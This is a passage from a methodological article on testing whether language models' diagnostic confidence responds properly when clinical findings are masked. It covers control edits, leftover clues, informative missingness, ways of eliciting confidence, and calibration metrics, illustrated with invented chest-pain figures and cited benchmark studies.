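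The figures show how much a single report can help with the patient it describes, but they don't measure how much a language model memorises, because these programs aren't language models. A language model with web search might also find the report, so a researcher should turn search off or block the source. Feng and colleagues took a similar precaution when they built a reference collection from published case reports, using document identifiers and text similarity to exclude the reports their test cases came from.

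### Control edits

Deleting a finding without leaving a placeholder avoids the most visible cue, and Zhu and colleagues recommend it for audits that use text classifiers. But deletion still shortens the text and may make it read oddly, so the researcher also needs a control edit, which is a change of the same form and length that removes no diagnostic evidence.

Suppose the chest-pain case without the angiogram also contains the sentence "The patient had a knee operation twelve years ago." It is about as long as the troponin sentence and has almost no bearing on the diagnosis. The researcher can edit either sentence in either of two ways. A model that gave 97% to the unedited text might answer as follows (invented results):

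| | Sentence deleted | Sentence replaced by a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Knee operation | 96% | 88% |
| Troponin result | 90% | 82% |

Replacing the troponin result with the placeholder lowers confidence by 15 points, close to the warranted drop of about 14 on the invented figures. But the control edit, which replaces the knee operation with the same placeholder, lowers confidence by 9, so only 6 of the 15 points come from losing the troponin result. Silent deletion also gives 6 points (96 − 90). The model is therefore responding to the evidence less than half as much as it should, which the 15-point drop alone would not show. The subtraction assumes that the two effects add up, which a researcher can check by comparing the columns, as here.

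Andrew's light rewording is another kind of control edit. It kept each note between 70% and 140% of its original length, but it didn't fully match the removal edit, which also restructured the text and put the diagnosis before the treatment. A good control for a masked case would make those changes too.

Silent deletion can itself produce misleading results. Liao and colleagues counted suspicious effects, such as an absent symptom that seemed to make a disease more likely, first with findings deleted and then with "not specified" in their place. For BioMistral the count fell from 1.38 per case to 0.15, so most of the apparent errors depended on the deletion. For Qwen it fell only from 2.38 to 2.17. A simple precaution is to run the test both ways and keep only the results that appear in both.

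### Adding text that changes nothing

A researcher can also test a model's stability by adding text with no new clinical information. Feng and colleagues gave nine models 1,050 cases from published reports, one finding at a time. After each finding, a model could give a diagnosis or wait for more. At several points in each case, the researchers made two copies of the conversation. They repeated an earlier finding in one and added an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about sunny weather, to the other.

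The model's next response should have been the same in both copies, but it differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. Other harmless changes had effects of a similar size or larger:

| Change | Cases or comparisons with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| Repeated finding or irrelevant sentence | 5.5–34.4% |
| New letters for the ten candidate diagnoses | 9.7–28.8% |
| Same findings in a different order | 29.0–52.9% |

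Outcomes here include waiting as well as the diagnosis, so a difference is not always a change of diagnosis. The first row covers only the next response, while the other two cover the final result. The figures still give a rough idea of the background noise. If masking a finding changes a model's decision in 20% of cases, and adding a remark about the weather changes it in 15%, the masking result is weak evidence that the model used the finding.

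Changes in confidence may be less noisy than changes in decisions. When a model received the same findings in two different orders, it usually assigned very similar probabilities to the ten diagnoses, but its final outcomes differed in up to 20.6% of such pairs. A small shift in probability can move a model from waiting to answering, so a researcher who records only the decision may mistake that shift for a large effect.

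For 318 cases, Feng and colleagues also wrote a weak and a strong piece of misleading evidence for the same wrong diagnosis and inserted them in the same format at the same place. The strong version raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by 11.1 to 24.6 points more than the weak one did. Since both versions added the same type of finding, the difference must come mostly from what the finding meant. The same design would work for masking, by removing a strong finding from one copy of a case and a weak one of the same type and length from the other.

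### Searching for traces

Researchers can use a simple classifier to check a whole dataset for traces of editing. They train it to tell full cases from masked ones by their words and length, then test it on new patients. Both versions of each patient's case go in either the training set or the test set. If the test set has equal numbers of full and masked cases, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A classifier can score higher even when the masking has no fault, because masked cases should lack words such as "troponin". The researcher should check which words the classifier weights most heavily. Placeholders, stock phrases or broken punctuation would be cues added by the masking. In a stricter test, the researcher removes the names of the findings from all the texts, then has the classifier separate masked cases from control edits. If it still does much better than chance, the editing has left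 a pattern that a language model could also pick up.

Andrew found that a rule with no training could get 65.1% of the original timeline notes right using only which event came first in the text and how many day numbers it contained. This exposed a flaw in the notes, which came from three templates, each with its own layout.

Catching leftover clues requires a different search, for words that imply the removed finding. For the troponin result, the search terms might include "cardiac enzymes", "NSTEMI" (a heart attack without ST elevation, which doctors diagnose from troponin) and the drugs that doctors start once the result is back. Abbreviations may also be worth including, since the most useful words for the classifier in HindAudit included some, such as "PE" and "DVT" (clots in the lung and in a deep vein), that a list of full disease names would miss.

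A word list will not catch every clue. In Andrew's study, the model acting as judge could still infer the order of events in 269 of the 507 accepted edits (53%), even though no time words from the list remained. Often the clue lay in how a sentence expressed cause or purpose. For example, "She started antibiotics for the pneumonia" contains no time word but implies that the diagnosis came first. After the word search, it is therefore worth giving a language model the same task as the clinicians in the blinded check, which is to guess the missing finding and point to the words behind the guess. That model should be different from the model under test, or the researcher will select the cases that the tested model finds hardest.

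## Whether masked cases resemble real missing information

Even when a masked case contains no leftover clues, it can differ from the incomplete records that doctors work with. The reason information is missing from a real record is often itself evidence about the patient. Many real patients also have conflicting findings or never get a firm diagnosis. A model's results on masked cases may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour in a clinic.

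### Why the information is missing

A doctor who doesn't order a test has usually judged it unnecessary, so the missing result is itself evidence about the patient. Statisticians call this informative missingness. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how informative test orders are, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests (86%), the mere presence of an order was associated with survival about three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test usually did worse, with 22 exceptions that included cholesterol tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups.

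Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a test predicted survival better than its result in 118 (68%) of the 174 tests where timing or result improved the prediction. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom test blood at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient. The study used deliberately simple models of survival, so its figures don't show how much a missing test should change a diagnosis.

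A missing result in a masked case tends to mean the opposite of what it means in a clinic. A missing troponin result in a clinic often means that the doctor expected it to be normal, whereas in a masked case the researcher removed it because it supported the diagnosis.

Take the version of the chest-pain case with nothing but the pain, where the invented figures used earlier give odds of 0.5, or a 33% chance of a heart attack. Suppose that doctors order troponin for 95% of such patients who are having a heart attack and 60% of those who aren't. A missing order then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. The right answer depends on why the result is missing:

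| Reason for the gap | Odds of infarction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor didn't order the test | 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.06 | 6% |
| A program deleted troponin from every note, whatever the result | 0.5 | 33% |
| A researcher deleted the result because it supported the diagnosis | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 80% |

When evidence is deleted silently, a reader can't tell which row applies. A model that treated the gap as a doctor's decision would give 6%, and a researcher who expected 33% would mark it as underconfident.

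Language models may not treat a missing test as evidence unless they are told to. In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) gave language models laboratory tests from the first 48 hours of 500 emergency admissions to a coronary care unit and asked for each patient's probability of dying in hospital. A simple statistical model predicted better when its inputs also included which tests were missing. The language models did not use this information without instructions, even when the prompt listed a test as "Not measured", but they could adjust their estimates when the instructions explained how to treat missing tests.

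The outcome was death rather than a diagnosis, but the same habit could make a model look better on masked cases than it would be in a clinic. A model that treats every missing result as uninformative would answer 33% in the example, as the researcher expects. It would also answer 33% for a real patient whose doctor saw no reason to order the test.

Teaching a model one fixed meaning for gaps wouldn't solve this. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, warns that informative gaps help prediction in a new setting only if the reasons for them are the same there. For example, a missing troponin result is weak evidence about a patient if the clinic doesn't offer the test.

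Masked cases probably most resemble real cases where a result exists but hasn't reached the doctor. The 13.6% figure for primary care reflects this kind of gap.

### Patients without a confirmed diagnosis

Every masked case needs a reference diagnosis, so the source patient must have one on record. This excludes people whom doctors sent home without an explanation and people whose disease nobody found. It also favours records from late in an illness over early ones. Agniel and colleagues point out that the date on a diabetes code is when a doctor made the diagnosis, not when the disease began. Discharge notes also add hindsight, because whoever wrote them already knew the diagnosis.

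The selection can change the confidence that a text seems to warrant. Imagine 300 patients who arrive with chest pain and no other findings (invented figures):

| | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Firm diagnosis on record | 90 | 80 |
| No firm diagnosis on record | 10 | 120 |

One third of all these patients have had a heart attack, but among the 170 with a firm diagnosis, 90 have had one, or 53%. If a researcher can use only those 170 cases, a model that answers 33%, the correct figure for the whole group, will look underconfident by 20 points, while a model that answers 53% will look perfectly calibrated.

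The bias could also go in the opposite direction for a disease that doctors often miss. To find out, a researcher would have to follow up the undiagnosed patients, which takes time and often more tests.

Masked cases start from well-documented patients, who are probably also sicker than average because doctors test sicker patients more. A model might therefore be well calibrated on masked versions of severe cases but overconfident about mild ones.

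### The share of incomplete notes

Zhou and colleagues balanced their main dataset so that half of the notes are incomplete. This lets a model train equally on both kinds of note, but it can make a detector of incomplete notes look more useful than it would be in many clinics.

Suppose a detector has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 80% of the incomplete notes, and 80% specificity, so it leaves 80% of the complete notes unflagged. Its precision is the share of flagged notes that really are incomplete:

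precision = (sensitivity × share incomplete) / (sensitivity × share incomplete + (1 − specificity) × share complete)

If half the notes are incomplete, this is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80%. If only 13.6% are incomplete, it is 0.109 / (0.109 + 0.173) = 39%. The table shows the results for 1,000 notes, including a rate of 48%, which is close to the rate Zhou and colleagues cite for insufficient physical examinations in psychiatric emergencies.

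| Share incomplete | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 48% | 384 | 104 | 79% |
| 13.6% | 109 | 173 | 39% |

If 13.6% of notes are incomplete, a doctor who followed up every flag would find nothing missing in about three cases out of five. The detector would need a specificity of about 97% to regain 80% precision at the same sensitivity. But unflagged notes become more trustworthy, since about 4% of them are incomplete, compared with 20% in the balanced set.

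A 50:50 split therefore resembles at least one kind of clinic, since the psychiatric figure is close to it. But neither published rate measures the same thing as the ConfiDx labels. A missing letter may have no bearing on the diagnostic criteria, and a note can fail the criteria because nobody ordered the test. A hospital wanting to use such a detector would have to review a sample of its own notes to learn the true share.

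The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the test set. They may not, because a detector that has learned to recognize deleted evidence could miss a real gap that looks different.

### Unclear diseases and conflicting findings

The diseases in a masked dataset may be easier to judge than those that cause doctors the most trouble. Zhou and colleagues motivate their work partly with gaps in psychiatric emergency care and primary care, but their notes cover only heart, liver and hormonal diseases with clear diagnostic criteria. Without such criteria, doctors can have every available finding and still disagree about the diagnosis. A model that has learned to detect unmet criteria would have none to check in these cases.

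Even for diseases with good criteria, missing evidence is only one source of doubt. Zhou and colleagues include ambiguous signs and inconclusive laboratory findings in their definition of diagnostic uncertainty, but they made their incomplete notes by masking evidence. Masking can expose a conflict already in the note, but it can't add a conflicting finding.

For example, a patient might have chest pain and ST elevation but normal troponin on repeated tests. If the normal results have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 (an invented figure), the odds of infarction are 0.25 × 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.5, or a probability of 33%. The patient with chest pain alone has the same probability, though the two texts are very different. A model that becomes less confident whenever a text is short would do well on the pain-only case, but it could be badly overconfident about the patient with conflicting results. Nazzal's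 artificial cases include a separate conflicting condition that can be used to check for this.

Researchers can also create ambiguity in the answer options. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions with increasing numbers of plausible wrong options, and sometimes replaced the correct option with a way to decline. On difficult journal cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 declined about half the time when the last option was "None of the Above", but only 25% of the time when it was "I don't know". Declining was the right response in both versions, so the wording alone had a large effect. As in the earlier tests that removed the correct option, the description of the patient stays the same, so these questions don't show how a model weighs conflicting findings.

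### The case for artificial removal

Despite these differences, artificially removing a test result can show whether that result affects a model's confidence, which ordinary records can't. Suppose a model is more confident about patients with a troponin result than about patients without one. The result may have raised its confidence, but doctors also order the test for patients who look more likely to be having a heart attack, so the two groups would differ even if the model ignored troponin.

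A matched pair avoids this problem because both texts describe the same patient. The researcher also knows the reference diagnosis and exactly which finding was masked. With an ordinary incomplete record, researchers may never learn what the missing test would have shown.

Statisticians use artificial gaps for similar reasons when they test methods for filling in missing data. *Moving Beyond Medical Statistics* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 46 such studies of health records. Researchers simulated gaps that occur completely at random in 29 studies, gaps that depend on other recorded data in 20, and gaps that depend on the missing information itself in 21. Some studies used more than one pattern. Real records seem to mix these patterns. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* gives the example of white blood cell counts, which doctors were less likely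 to order for patients who were doing well.

Researchers could also estimate from real records how often doctors skip each test for patients with particular symptoms, then mask results at those rates, including normal results. Some masked cases would then lack evidence against the reference diagnosis, and confidence in it should rise. This would make the gaps more realistic while keeping the matched pairs, but the cases would still leave out undiagnosed patients.

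### Revealing a case in stages

Researchers can reveal the details of a case in the order a doctor might learn them, without deleting any. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, did this with 21 models and 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models first had to list the plausible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis). They then answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment as they received more information. Each model worked through every case three times.

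The models failed least often on the final diagnosis and most often at the start, on the differential diagnosis, where their failure rates often exceeded 80%. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the announcement of the study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, makes the stronger claim that every model failed more than 80% of the time.

"Failure" here means any answer that omitted a correct option or included an incorrect one. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all eight right only 17% of the time and fails 83% of the time. In the study's regression on accuracy, the gap between the differential and the final diagnosis was about 21 percentage points, which is substantial but much less dramatic.

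The early stages are plausible texts, with no placeholders or broken sentences. But the task changes along with the evidence, from listing every plausible disease to naming the final diagnosis. A poor differential could therefore reflect the harder task rather than a failure to cope with missing information. Rao and colleagues also didn't measure confidence, and they left optional reasoning settings off, which probably makes the results too pessimistic for models as people now use them. The cases were public, so the models may have seen them in training.

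### Measuring confidence during a consultation

Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, kept the task the same at every stage and measured confidence. They used 583 cases: 171 artificial patients from DDXPlus, 231 doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD and 181 exam questions from MedQA. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 diagnosed each case after seeing 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of it. The researchers compared 27 ways of measuring confidence, but only 11 work when a model's internal probabilities are unavailable, as they are for GPT-4.1.

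Accuracy rose roughly linearly as the models received more information. When GPT-4.1 stated its confidence as a number, its average confidence and accuracy had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 across the three datasets. But each correlation is based on only six averages, one per information level, and doesn't measure whether the confidence was too high. A model whose confidence rose from 90% to 95% while its accuracy rose from 20% to 60% could have a correlation near 1.

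The same confidence scores were much less useful for judging individual answers. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, GPT-4.1 gave the correct one higher confidence 68% of the time on DDXPlus and 63% on MediTOD, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ren and colleagues also tested confidence in simulated consultations, where a program kept asking a virtual patient questions until its confidence passed a threshold. With a measure based on the average probability of the words in the answer, the program stopped after 5.2 utterances on average and was right 24% of the time. With stated confidence, it stopped after 25.0 utterances and was right 36% of the time. The researchers' own method, MedConf, looks up the usual symptoms of the proposed disease and checks whether the patient's account supports, lacks or contradicts each one. It also reached 36% accuracy, but in 17.8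 utterances. The choice of threshold may explain part of these differences, since the methods use their scales differently.

This design follows the same patient through a plausible sequence and shows whether low confidence leads to useful questions. Its weakness is that equal shares of the text can contain very different amounts of evidence. In the chest-pain case, the next 20% of the text could contain the angiogram or an old knee operation. The consultations are also less natural than they look, because GPT-4.1 wrote the DDXPlus dialogues from structured data. GPT-4.1 was also one of the two models tested on them.

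### Writing incomplete scenarios

Researchers can also write short scenarios in which they can prove whether the missing information matters. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) built 94 such scenarios around 16 clinical scoring systems for *ClinDet-Bench*. A physician wrote complete cases and then removed information step by step, so this is still masking, though the patients are invented.

One of the systems, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. Two or more points mean high risk. If a 65-year-old has had a stroke, the risk is high whatever the rest of the record would show. If the scenario says only that the patient is 65, the total could be anything from 0 to 5, so the right answer is "Unable to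 determine".

In general, the researchers calculate the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow. If both are on the same side of the threshold, the missing items can't change the answer. This method gives an exact label without a panel and identifies models that decline to answer whenever something is missing.

Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, each only on the scoring systems it could explain correctly. With a plain prompt, the models got 93% to 100% of the complete cases right, and 80% to 100% of the incomplete cases that still had a definite answer. When the missing information left the answer open, they correctly declined to answer only 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) of the time. A prompt that strongly warned against mistakes raised GPT-5.2's rate to 57%. Across models and prompts, higher rates of correctly declining tended to come with higher rates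 of declining unnecessarily.

When the models reasoned step by step, 102 of their 125 errors came from assuming plausible values for missing items. In one scenario, a man with acute pancreatitis scored no points on four known items, and four blood results were missing. The threshold for severe disease was three points. Gemini 3 Pro treated three abnormal results as unlikely and answered "Not met". This was wrong under the rule because the missing results could still have added three or four points.

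Its conclusion might still have been sensible as a probability estimate, though. If each missing result had a 20% chance of being abnormal, independently of the others, the chance of at least three would be 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 2.7%. A model could then justifiably be 97% confident that the man didn't meet the threshold. In a real note, the assumption could be even safer if the doctor had left out results because they were normal. The scenarios therefore have exact labels for whether an answer is certain, but not for how confident a model should be when it isn't.

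## Eliciting confidence and scoring it

Once the matched pairs are sound, the researcher gets a confidence figure from the model for each version and scores it. Rewording the question can change the model's confidence almost as much as removing a finding does. A model can also do very well on the standard scores while giving every masked case the same confidence as its full case.

### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

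| Method | What it measures | When the researcher obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | The model's own estimate of a probability | Before or after the diagnosis |
| Token probability | How strongly the model favours a particular word or letter | Before the diagnosis, or as the model writes it |
| Agreement among repeated answers | How much the diagnosis varies from one attempt to the next | After several diagnoses |
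| Sufficiency judgement | Whether the text meets some standard of evidence | Before or after the diagnosis |
| Request for more information | Uncertainty mixed with caution | Alongside the diagnosis, or instead of it |

A stated number is the easiest to collect, but the researcher has to specify which probability the number represents. The researcher could ask how likely the model's diagnosis is to be correct, how likely the patient is to be having a heart attack, or how likely the model is to name the right disease if it tries. Suppose the text mentions only chest pain, and given that evidence the probability of acid reflux is 40% and that of a heart attack is 33%. A model that diagnoses reflux should answer 40% to the first question and 33% to the second. The answer to the third depends on how often the model picks each disease.

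Nazzal asked for a diagnosis, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a yes or no on whether more information was needed, all in one reply. Naming the two diagnoses in the prompt, instead of labelling them A and B, lowered gpt-4.1-nano's confidence by 3.2 points, while missing information lowered it by 4.8. A researcher should therefore use identical wording for the complete and masked versions of a case. Each version should also be given in a fresh conversation so that the model can't use findings it saw earlier.

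Before writing each token, which is a word or part of a word, a model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Some of the methods that Ren and colleagues compared combine the probabilities of all the tokens in the diagnosis, for instance by averaging them. But one disease can have several names, which splits the probability among them. If a model would write "myocardial infarction" 40% of the time, "heart attack" 35% and "STEMI" 20%, it would name the same disease 95% of the time, but no single wording has a probability above 40%.

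A one-letter answer avoids the problem of synonyms. Li and colleagues tell the model not to solve the case but to reply A if the information is sufficient for a correct answer, or S to seek more. They then compute

confidence = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_S)),

where ℓ_A and ℓ_S are the model's raw scores for the two letters. If A scores 2 higher than S, the confidence is 88%. This turns a sufficiency judgement into a graded figure, but it works only if the developer gives access to the scores.

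To measure agreement, the researcher asks for the diagnosis several times and takes the share of the most common answer. If six answers out of ten are "heart attack", three "reflux" and one "lung clot", agreement is 60%. Unlike the success rate, agreement can be calculated without the reference diagnosis, but it too is 100% for a model that always guesses "heart attack" from chest pain. Agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, nearly all the answers will be the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this also changes the behaviour being studied.

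A request for more information is the closest of these to what a doctor does, and the hardest to interpret. Nazzal notes that the answer to his yes-or-no question depends on whether the case is undecided, how cautious the model is, and where it sets its threshold for asking. A cardiologist who is 97% sure of a heart attack will still want an angiogram, because it shows which artery to open. Nazzal suggests separating "the case is undecided" from "more information would be useful", since only the first is a judgement about the evidence for the diagnosis.

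### Before or after the diagnosis

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a model's confidence estimates different quantities before and after it answers. Before answering, the model can estimate only its chance of solving the problem, P(correct | text). Afterwards, it can estimate the chance that the answer it gave is right, P(correct | text, reasoning, answer). Suppose a model reads a masked case ten times, answers "heart attack" seven times and "reflux" three times, and the patient had a heart attack. The right confidence beforehand is 70% on every attempt. Afterwards, confidence should be higher on the seven attempts that ended in "heart attack" than on the other three.

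Confidence stated before the diagnosis is a better test of whether the model has detected a gap in the text, because it can't depend on how one attempt turned out. Confidence stated after the diagnosis is what a doctor would see next to the model's answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two and found that confidence stated afterwards was better calibrated and predicted correctness better in nearly all settings, though usually by a modest margin. The gain was largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal its difficulty.

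A model asked for its confidence after it answers may be overconfident because the answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer that appears as its own with its confidence in an answer that appears to come from the user. In a masked case, this bias may keep the model confident even though a finding that supports the diagnosis is missing. One way to check is to present the same diagnosis as a colleague's suggestion and see whether confidence then falls more when the finding is removed.

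### Next-word probability is not pre-test probability

A pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before the next test result arrives. A language model's next-word probabilities estimate how a text continues, and Gao and colleagues explain that training fits them to the patterns of written language. This training does not make the probability of the letter "A", when it labels the answer "sepsis", equal to the share of patients who have sepsis.

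Two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, received the age, vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients, written as sentences. They had to say whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure, answering A for yes and B for no. The probability of A always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient or disease, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure.

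Asking the models for a percentage worked no better. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation of sick from healthy patients scores 100, the letter probabilities averaged 49.9 and the stated percentages 50.9. Yet the models' internal representations of the sentences contained some information that neither the letter nor the percentage reflected. When Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on those representations, it did nearly as well for sepsis as one trained on the original measurements.

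Both models are now old. In the newer ones that Li and colleagues tested, the probability of answering "A = sufficient" did predict success on clinical cases better than chance, even before any special training. But its level was unreliable. With the same prompt, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident and Kimi K2.6 was underconfident. A token probability can therefore be useful for comparing two versions of a case within one model, even if 80% doesn't mean an 80% chance of success.

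### Three standard scores

Suppose a model gives n diagnoses. Let pᵢ be its confidence in diagnosis i, and let cᵢ be 1 if that diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The researcher sorts the diagnoses into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and computes

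ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of diagnoses in bin b. Lower is again better, but the result depends partly on how many bins the researcher uses.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether correct diagnoses get higher confidence than incorrect ones. For a randomly chosen correct diagnosis and a randomly chosen incorrect one,

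AUROC = P(the correct one has higher confidence) + ½ P(both have equal confidence).

An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged. It can't be calculated without some wrong answers, so Nazzal could not compute it for gpt-5.5, which got all 108 of his scorable trials right.

In an invented example, the model makes ten diagnoses. It gives five of them 90% confidence, and four of these are right. It gives the other five 60% confidence, and two are right.

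- The Brier score is (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225.
- ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.
- There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect diagnosis. The correct one has higher confidence in 12 pairs and equal confidence in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

### How good scores can hide a failure

Finlay and colleagues warn that a model can get a good ECE by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time. Gao and colleagues' results include an example. For sepsis, the letter probabilities were almost identical for every patient but happened to be fairly close to the share of patients with sepsis. Their ECE was 0.07 in both models, slightly better than the 0.09 of the classifier trained on the original measurements. For heart failure, which was much rarer, the letter probabilities had an ECE of 0.21 in one model and 0.25 in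 the other.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) describes a general problem with calibrated scores. Each score is the average of the true probabilities of the cases that receive it, and those probabilities can differ widely.

AUROC would expose a model that gave the same confidence to everything, but not one that distinguishes easy patients from hard ones and ignores the masking. Suppose a test has 100 easy patients and 100 hard ones, each with a full and a masked case (invented figures):

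| | Correct on full cases | Correct on masked cases | Model A's confidence, full / masked | Model B's confidence, full / masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy patients | 100% | 80% | 90% / 90% | 100% / 80% |
| Hard patients | 20% | 0% | 10% / 10% | 20% / 0% |

Model A's confidence never changes when evidence disappears, while model B's confidence is exactly right for every text. Over all 400 texts they score as follows:

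| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Average fall in confidence after masking | 0 points | 20 points |

Most published models would probably do worse than model A on its first three scores. Li and colleagues note that scores pooled over a whole test set reward a model for distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. The differences between patients here are so large that the 20-point effect of masking barely changes these scores.

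Computing ECE separately for full and masked cases would reveal model A's error, which is 10 points in each group. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) takes a similar approach with InfoECE, which measures calibration at each level of information. It also uses Kendall's τ to check whether confidence rises as clues accumulate. Apart from ties, τ is the share of pairs of turns in which the later turn has higher confidence, minus the share in which it has lower confidence. It doesn't measure the size of a rise, so going from 90% to 91% counts as much as going from 30% to 90%. When confidence was measured by agreement among repeated answers, it often showed only a weak upward trend. The probability that a model assigned to having enough information usually rose most consistently.

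### Calibration and evidence sensitivity

Li and colleagues express their two requirements, calibration and evidence sensitivity, as formulas. Let c(x) be the model's confidence given version x of a case, and p(x) its chance of answering that version correctly.

1. Calibration: among all versions that receive confidence q, the average of p(x) is q.
2. Evidence sensitivity: for any two versions s and t of the same case, c(t) − c(s) ≈ p(t) − p(s).

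The second requirement is the one that model A breaks. To measure by how much, Li and colleagues define the change gap between two versions,

δ_st = (c_t − c_s) − (p_t − p_s),

which is zero if confidence changes by exactly as much as the chance of success. For a case with m versions, the split of the average squared error into an error in the average and an error in the changes is then:

(1/m) Σ_s (c_s − p_s)² = (c̄ − p̄)² + (1/2m²) Σ_s Σ_t δ_st²

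Here c̄ and p̄ are the averages of confidence and success over the versions. The proof starts from the fact that the average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The variance of any set of numbers is half the average squared difference over all ordered pairs of them, and the difference between the errors on two versions is the change gap.

The smallest example is one matched pair. Suppose a model answers the full case correctly 90% of the time and the masked case 30% of the time, and its confidence is 0.6 on both. Its average confidence equals its average success, so the first part is zero. The change gap δ is (0.6 − 0.6) − (0.3 − 0.9) = 0.6. With two versions, the second part is δ²/4 = 0.36/4 = 0.09, so the whole error comes from the model's confidence staying the same when the evidence is masked. Direct calculation gives the same total, because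 confidence is off by 0.3 on each version and 0.3² = 0.09.

| Confidence, full / masked | Error in the average | Error in the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 / 0.45 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

No other constant would do better than 0.6. For any confidence that is the same across all versions, the second part equals the variance of the success rate. The confidence of the model in the third row is 10 points too low on both versions, so a researcher could correct it by adding 10 points to each, but no such adjustment would help the first model.

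These totals compare confidence with a success rate. An ordinary Brier score compares it with single answers that are right or wrong, so it also includes the chance variation in each answer. For the first model it would be 0.24, of which 0.15 is chance variation that would remain even if confidence matched the success rate exactly. Li and colleagues calculate Brier scores against success rates from ten answers, so their figures look much better than ordinary Brier scores would for the same models. The split is plain algebra and also works if p comes from a panel of clinicians or a simulation.

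### Redundant and decisive findings

A fall in confidence after masking is a success only if its size depends on which finding the researcher removes. In the chest-pain example, removing the troponin result should lower confidence by about 1 point while the angiogram is still in the text, and by about 14 points once the angiogram is gone. A model whose confidence drops 7.5 points both times has the right average fall, but it has not distinguished a redundant finding from an important one and may be responding only to the shorter text.

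Li and colleagues saw this pattern outside medicine, on questions whose answers depend on a chain of three paragraphs. Without special training, a model's confidence rose with every relevant paragraph they added. Its confidence averaged 0.71 with the first two paragraphs, although it almost never answered correctly (accuracy 0.06) until it had the third. Except for the version with no paragraphs, every version contained three, with irrelevant paragraphs replacing any that were withheld, so length can't explain the rise.

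Their change correlation is a test for this:

ρ_Δ = Corr(c_t − c_s, p̂_t − p̂_s)

where p̂ is the measured success rate. The correlation runs over all pairs of versions of the same case, ordered from less evidence to more. Because a correlation subtracts the average change, a model gets no credit for confidence that rises equally with every addition. It gets credit only if confidence rises more for the findings that improve its answers more.

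Like any correlation, the change correlation ignores size, so a model whose confidence always moved by a tenth of the correct amount would score 1. Li and colleagues therefore also report the average absolute change gap (ΔMAE). If most removals in the test set make little difference to success, ΔMAE can favour a model whose confidence hardly changes. On the emergency admissions, Kimi K2.6's stated confidence had a slightly better ΔMAE than its specially trained confidence (0.182 against 0.188), but a much worse change correlation (0.25 against 0.47). A study should report both measures because either alone could mislead.

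### The always-uncertain baseline

In the ConfiDx study, Zhou and colleagues score yes-or-no labels instead of percentages. Their main score, uncertainty accuracy, is the fraction of uncertain notes that a model correctly recognises. Most researchers would call this recall, or sensitivity. Leaving complete notes out of the formula is a serious weakness, because a model that labelled every note "uncertain" would score a perfect 1.0.

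Zhou and colleagues also report F1, which takes false alarms into account:

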